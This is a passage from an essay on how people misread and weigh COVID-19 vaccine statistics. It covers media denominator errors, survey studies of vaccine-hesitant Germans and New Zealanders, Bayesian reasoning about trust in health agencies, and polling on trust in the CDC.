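Commentators who made fun of the August answers got denominators wrong themselves. The Washington Examiner's *People overestimate COVID-19, underestimate vaccines* (2021) reported that 0.89% of unvaccinated Americans had been hospitalized with COVID-19 since the vaccines arrived. PJ Media's *Poll Shows Most Americans Wildly Overestimate COVID Hospitalization Risks* (2021) misreported this as fewer than 1% of unvaccinated people *infected* with the virus. Many unvaccinated people had never been infected, so the risk for those who had must have been higher. If a quarter had been infected, for instance, their risk would have been about 3.6%.

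The Washington Examiner wrote that Democrats overestimated "the percentage of hospitalized unvaccinated people who got COVID-19". Read literally, this means the share of unvaccinated hospital patients who had the virus, which reverses the conditional probability. The article gave a figure of 0.01% for vaccinated people and concluded that the vaccine was 99% effective at keeping people out of hospital. But its count for the unvaccinated began in December 2020 and so included the winter wave, which exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

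Even Rothwell's introduction describes the survey as being about the risk of hospitalisation "after contracting COVID-19", although the questions covered everyone, infected or not.

People can also mislead using only correct figures. In an experiment that Brookings describes, researchers showed people short, accurate news items chosen at random. Some were alarming, such as a record number of new cases, and others were reassuring, such as the small share of deaths that were among children. Depending on the item, support for reopening schools ranged from 43% to 60% among Biden voters and from 64% to 80% among Trump voters. The gap between the two groups could therefore be as small as 4 points or as large as 37.

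### What vaccine-hesitant Germans complained about

Between December 2022 and February 2023, Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 763 German residents who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccination (*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2024). They asked whether statements by politicians and scientists had changed respondents' attitudes to vaccines in general, and whether respondents had found the statements incomprehensible.

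Of the 265 people who had become more sceptical, 91% said yes to the second question. But to see whether incomprehensible statements went together with scepticism, we need to compare people who found them incomprehensible with those who did not:

| | More sceptical | No change | More open-minded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found statements incomprehensible | 242 (42%) | 315 (54%) | 23 (4%) | 580 |
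| Did not | 23 (13%) | 93 (51%) | 67 (37%) | 183 |

People who found the statements incomprehensible were about three times as likely to have become more sceptical. Poor communication may have put them off vaccines, or people who already distrusted officials may have been more inclined to call the officials' statements incomprehensible. Respondents were also describing their own change of mind from memory.

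"Incomprehensible" also seems to have meant something closer to "contradicted by events". When participants chose their main reason from a list, 37% of those who had become more sceptical chose a mismatch between official claims and what happened, and 35% chose a mismatch between "90% effectiveness" and the number of vaccinated people they saw getting infected.

The second complaint may be partly a misunderstanding and partly justified. Some participants may have misread "90% effectiveness", as many people did in Tentori's experiments, or forgotten how many of their friends were vaccinated. But by the time of the survey, the Omicron variant had made the vaccines much less effective against infection. Anyone who had noticed this and kept hearing "90%" was right to object.

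When asked what information had been missing, participants most often put detailed figures on side effects first. We might therefore expect them to trust messages that included such figures. Wegwarth and colleagues showed everyone four messages about the vaccine and asked which was the most trustworthy:

| Benefit described as | Harms described as | Ranked most trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | Not mentioned | 29% |
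| Absolute risk | Absolute risk | 28% |
| Absolute risk | Not mentioned | 24% |
| Relative risk | Absolute risk | 19% |

The fullest message did no better than the one that gave only a relative benefit. About a third of the people who most wanted figures on side effects chose the relative-benefit message, which didn't mention any. Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that it seemed trustworthy because it was familiar, or that participants distrusted all four messages. Participants had to rank the messages, so they couldn't say they trusted none. Adding a denominator may therefore make a message more informative without making people believe it.

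### What New Zealanders thought the trials had tested

People can also be wrong about where a figure comes from. For *Widespread Public Misunderstanding of Pivotal Trials for COVID-19 Vaccines* (Gibson, 2022), a polling company asked 852 New Zealand adults in December 2021 what the trials of Pfizer's vaccine were designed to test. The possible answers were whether the vaccine prevented infection and transmission, whether it made symptoms less likely, whether it made serious illness and death less likely, or all of these.

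Gibson counts only the answer about symptoms as correct, because the main result of the trials was the number of people who developed symptoms and had a confirmed infection. Only 4% chose it, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, so most people seem to have had a definite but mistaken belief. "All of the above" is also a tempting answer for someone who isn't sure. Gibson's marking is rather strict, since Pfizer's trial recorded severe cases as a secondary result, though there were too few for a precise estimate.

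The public may have picked up this belief from experts. Gibson notes that three senior American health officials wrote in a medical journal that trials had shown the vaccines to be highly effective against infection, severe illness and death. The journal later published a letter correcting them.

Gibson worries that people who expect too much of these vaccines will lose confidence in all vaccines when they are disappointed. That is plausible, but the poll didn't measure confidence, and it doesn't show that the vaccines failed to prevent deaths. A critic who says "the trials never tested whether it saves lives, so it doesn't" treats a lack of evidence from one source as evidence of no effect. Researchers can study deaths in much larger populations after a vaccine is in use, as Morris did with the Israeli data.

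### Judging the source instead of the figures

Few New Zealanders could have checked how Pfizer ran its trial, so most had to rely on what others told them. Their prime minister had encouraged them to treat the government as their "single source of truth" about COVID-19. Some philosophers think that in this situation it is usually more sensible to decide whom to believe than to try to assess the evidence yourself.

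Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two options, assessing the question itself or assessing the experts, and calls the first "extremely unpromising" because experts have training that laypeople lack. Goldman therefore looked for evidence about the experts that a layperson could use: how well they argue against their rivals, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, any interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

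This leads to a strong defence of some people who dismiss official statistics. Suppose an agency announces that a vaccine has no serious safety problem. The announcement is evidence only to the extent that the agency would be less likely to make it if there were a problem. Leila thinks that the agency would make it 99% of the time if the vaccine was safe, but only 5% of the time if it wasn't. Martin thinks that officials would say the same thing 90% of the time even if they knew of a problem:

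Leila's likelihood ratio = 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8

Martin's likelihood ratio = 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

If both started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the vaccine was safe, Leila should now be 95% confident and Martin 52%. Both heard the same announcement and used Bayes' rule correctly. Teaching Martin more statistics wouldn't bring them closer, because they disagree about the agency.

Martin might also have reasons for his low opinion of officials. Besides the overstated claims of 2021, he could mention Anthony Fauci, then chief medical adviser to the US president, who estimated what share of people needed vaccination for herd immunity. Wegwarth and colleagues report that Fauci raised his estimate in stages from 60–70% to 85% and later explained that the earlier figures did not exactly reflect his beliefs, because he had considered what the public would accept. Their source is an opinion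 piece by Vinay Prasad, a critic of Fauci. But if officials adjust a number to influence behaviour, listeners have good reason to give their next number less weight.

The philosopher Maya Goldenberg thinks distrust of this kind is the main cause of vaccine hesitancy. In *Vaccines, values and science* (2019), she argues that public campaigns full of data fall short because people mistrust scientific institutions, not because they are ignorant of science. She notes that parents often mention medicine's close ties to drug companies. In a later book, she adds research fraud and discrimination against marginalised patients to the reasons for mistrust.

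Several surveys fit her view. The COVID States Project, which surveyed Americans during the pandemic, found that a third of those who believed false claims about COVID-19 vaccines knew that scientific and medical experts rejected those claims. Telling these people what experts think would probably achieve little. In 2021, KFF found that 57% of unvaccinated adults thought the news had generally exaggerated the seriousness of the pandemic.

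Trust can also change much faster than the evidence does. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% to 34% in the year after the leadership of the federal health agencies changed. Among Republicans it rose slightly, from 63% to 67%. A KFF poll (2026) measured trust in the CDC for reliable vaccine information. According to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*, 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of trust, and the figure for Democrats had been 88% in September 2023. Trust was higher among Republicans in the first poll and among Democrats in the second, probably because the questions differed, but both polls showed a steep fall among Democrats.

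Few of these people can have rechecked the CDC's calculations. Some presumably thought its new leaders made its advice less reliable, which is reasonable to consider, while others may have followed their party. Yet 89% of adults in the Harvard poll still said childhood vaccines were safe, compared with 94% in 2021–2022, so most people don't seem to take their views on vaccines directly from the CDC. Their own doctors may matter more. In June, KFF (2026) found that people without a trusted health care provider were generally more likely to believe false claims about vaccines, although such beliefs could also make people distrust their doctors.

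### Why trust does not repair a faulty inference

Trust is relevant to whether we should accept a figure, but not to what follows from it. If Martin believes the hospital's report that 9 of its 19 patients were vaccinated, he still can't conclude that the vaccine makes no difference. The same would be true if he got the figure from a health agency, a campaigner or his own visit to the ward. Leila's trust in a vaccine manufacturer wouldn't make up for misreading its efficacy figure.

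Distrust of official figures can't excuse most of the errors that Ordak found. He excluded posts that only shared other people's material, so the faulty inferences were the posters' own. A person who thinks all official figures are worthless shouldn't use an official count of vaccinated patients as evidence against the vaccine.

Distrust also supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw from it. After hearing the agency's announcement, Martin should be 52% confident that the vaccine is safe, almost exactly as confident as he was before. "They would say that anyway" is a reason to ignore the announcement. The announcement would be evidence of danger only if officials were more likely to call a vaccine safe when it wasn't than when it was. The questions about interests and past mistakes also apply to critics, including those who sell an alternative treatment.

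A defender of Martin could reply that the figure for the town's vaccine coverage comes from the health department, so Martin can't fill the gap in his argument without trusting the department. That is a fair reason to suspend judgement, but not to conclude that the vaccine fails. Martin could also make a rough check that doesn't rely on the department, by asking his neighbours. His conclusion would be right if 47% of the town had had the vaccine. If he asks 20 neighbours and 18 say they have had it, 47% is hard to believe, because the chance of finding so many in a random sample would be about 1 in 14,000. His neighbours aren't a random sample, so that figure is only a guide.

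Looking for such gaps can also help people decide whom to trust. The economist David Friedman argues that controversial subjects almost always have people with some claim to expertise on both sides, so we have to look at their arguments, not just their credentials or numbers. Laypeople should be modest about their ability to do this. The COVID States Project found that 48% of Americans who claimed expert knowledge of COVID-19 vaccines believed false claims about them. Martin would be unwise to overrule a pathologist about damage to a patient's heart, but he doesn't need medical training to notice that someone has quoted the vaccinated share of patients without the vaccinated share of the population. If a campaigner or an official keeps doing this after readers have pointed it out, Martin has a reason to trust that person less.
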